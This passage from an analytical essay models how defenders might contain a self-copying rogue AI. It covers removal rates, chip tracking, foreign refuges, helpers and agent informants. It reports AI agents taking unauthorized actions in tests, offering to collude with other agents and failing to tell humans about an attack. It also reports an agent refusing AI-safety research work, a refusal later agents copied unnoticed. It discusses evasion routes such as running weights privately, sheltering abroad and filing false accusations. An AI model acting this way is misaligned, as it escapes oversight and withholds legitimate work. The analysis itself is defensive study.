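Defenders can share flaws too. If most of them rely on one publicly available model, a rogue agent can practise against it. The economist Sylvain Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, suggests keeping some capable models in reserve, as doctors do with certain antibiotics, so that rogue agents have had no chance to adapt to them.

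### A race between copying and removal

Suppose a rogue AI starts with 100 copies and doubles them every week, and defenders then remove a fixed share. The number of copies falls only if they remove more than half each week. If they remove 40 percent, the number grows by a fifth each week (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), reaching about 3,800 after 20 weeks. If they remove 60 percent, it shrinks by a fifth each week (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), leaving about one copy after the same period.

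The share they need to remove depends on how fast the adversary grows:

| Time to double | Share to remove each week to prevent growth |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.3% |
| Three months | 5% |
| One week | 50% |
| One day | 99.2% |

Human groups rarely grow faster than the rate in the table's second row. In September 2014 the CIA estimated that Islamic State had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters, up from an earlier figure of about 10,000. This growth was exceptional and followed the capture of Mosul, and part of the increase in the estimate came from better intelligence. A recruit also has to travel, train and earn trust. By contrast, the largest openly available AI models take up about one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours.

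The invented figures understate the defender's difficulty in one respect, because they treat every copy as equally easy to find. Defenders will usually catch the careless copies first, and the survivors may learn from the attempt to remove them. Chassang points out that antibiotic doses too weak to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones, and argues that agents can likewise learn to get round weak safeguards they meet repeatedly. If defenders remove 60 percent of copies a week for ten weeks but only 40 percent afterwards, the rogue falls to about 11 copies and then recovers to about 66 by week 20. Even a single survivor that doubled weekly would pass 100 copies in seven weeks.

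If only 1,000 machines can run a copy and the defenders remove 40 percent of copies each week, the rogue AI, which doubles weekly, reaches that limit in week ten. After that, it grows back to 1,000 copies every week and the defenders cut it to 600, so they contain it but can't get rid of it.

The result changes if the rogue AI can't re-enter any machine the defenders clean. The number of copies then peaks at about 250 after five weeks, because the rogue is running out of machines. By week 17 fewer than one copy is left, although the defenders never removed more than 40 percent of the copies in a week. Repairing the flaw that let a copy in can therefore matter more than finding copies faster. When the FBI removed back doors from Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021, it left these repairs to the servers' owners.

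### Hardware and refuge

It is hard to estimate how many copies of itself an AI could run. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy needs eight chips, 1,000 copies need 8,000, and somebody would probably notice the missing capacity or the electricity bill. Five copies need only 40 chips. Hardware therefore limits a large population of copies much more than a small group in hiding.

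Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assessed the tools that governments could use to control this hardware. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but chips that securely report their location and models that run only on particular chips did not yet have working prototypes. Although the paper is about halting dangerous AI development, defenders could use the same tools to search for a rogue AI.

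Bollinger and colleagues propose watching the traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. The method stops working if the agent gets its own copy of the model and runs it on private machines.

Those machines could be in another country. Foreign sanctuaries protect human insurgents largely because borders restrain the defender, so they could protect an AI too. Barnett warns that smuggled chips are hard to trace and that some states may refuse inspections, especially of military data centres. The host might not know the AI was there. Carter found that a host can betray a terrorist group because it knows where the group is, but a host that betrayed a rogue AI might give up only one copy among many.

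### Who might help it

A rogue AI has no population that shares its language, religion or history of oppression, which should make it harder for it to find shelter. But people can become attached to software. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users were defending a familiar product, not a fugitive, but some people might still hide a copy of a rogue AI that had been useful to them or had persuaded them it was a victim. It could also pay helpers who didn't know whom they were working for.

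A state might shelter a rogue AI for the same reason that states sponsor rebels, to hurt a rival at low cost. But sheltering an AI would be riskier than sponsoring rebels, because the state might be unable to recapture an AI that had already copied itself abroad. Rwanda and Uganda could at least send troops after Kabila when he stopped obeying them.

Other AI agents are the most likely recruits, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The AI Security Institute later found agents taking unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and some left public messages offering to work with other agents. But refusals can also spread among agents. In an experiment at Anthropic, one agent expressed discomfort in its written reasoning and declined to invent new kinds of AI misbehaviour. Later agents that shared a notebook with it also declined, and staff did not notice for three days.

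It's unclear whether the agents persuaded each other in any of these cases. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that copies of one model may react alike to the same text. If so, a rogue agent would most easily recruit agents that run on its own model, and a defender could reduce the danger by using several models.

### Other agents as informants

Chassang proposes recruiting the surrounding agents to help with the defence, an idea he takes from research on civilians who inform on insurgents, including the information model. No central monitor can watch every exchange in a large population of agents, but the agents see many of these exchanges. He would train agents to recognize misbehaviour in others, keep the evidence, and explain it briefly to people or other agents.

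A program would have different reasons to inform than a villager does. It has no use for a clinic, and it has no children for a rogue to threaten. Its willingness to report would therefore have to come from training. The July agents had evidently not learned this, since they told no human about the attack. Chassang offers the proposal as an analogy and has not tested it.

He did test whether agents can discipline each other by refusing to cooperate. In his simulation, 100 AI farmers grow either hops or barley and must trade to make beer. Each decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to spend on expanding its farm. Generous farmers expand more slowly, so selfish ones replace them. Farmers that shared with humans but traded with anyone soon died out. Those that shared and refused to trade with selfish partners lasted longer, but they lost trade whenever they were outnumbered.

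The best performers adjusted their rules to their surroundings. They gave humans at least half their beer when a partner promised to share, gave 30 percent otherwise, and became less strict about partners when sharing was rare. Over the whole simulation, humans received about 4,330 units of beer from these groups, compared with 3,470 from groups that started with unconditional rules. A rule-bound defender might likewise do better with rules that allow for emergencies than with rules that stay the same however the contest is going. But even the flexible farmers became less generous over time, and the statistical evidence for their advantage was borderline.

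In the simulation, every farmer could also read its partner's principles before trading, but a real rogue AI could hide or misstate its own, as Chassang acknowledges. Refusing to trade also would not punish a system that can do everything itself, which is how one of the interviewed experts imagined a rogue AI.

Informants might have to run on a different model from the agents they watch. One expert worried that copies of the same model inside and outside a company could work together to steal the company's data. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The tests were small, but they suggest that one model may not share another's faults.

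False reports would be a problem even if every informant were honest. If a million agents each raised a false alarm once every 1,000 days, investigators would receive 1,000 false reports a day. A rogue could add more by accusing the agents that had noticed it, much as villagers in a civil war denounce their personal enemies.
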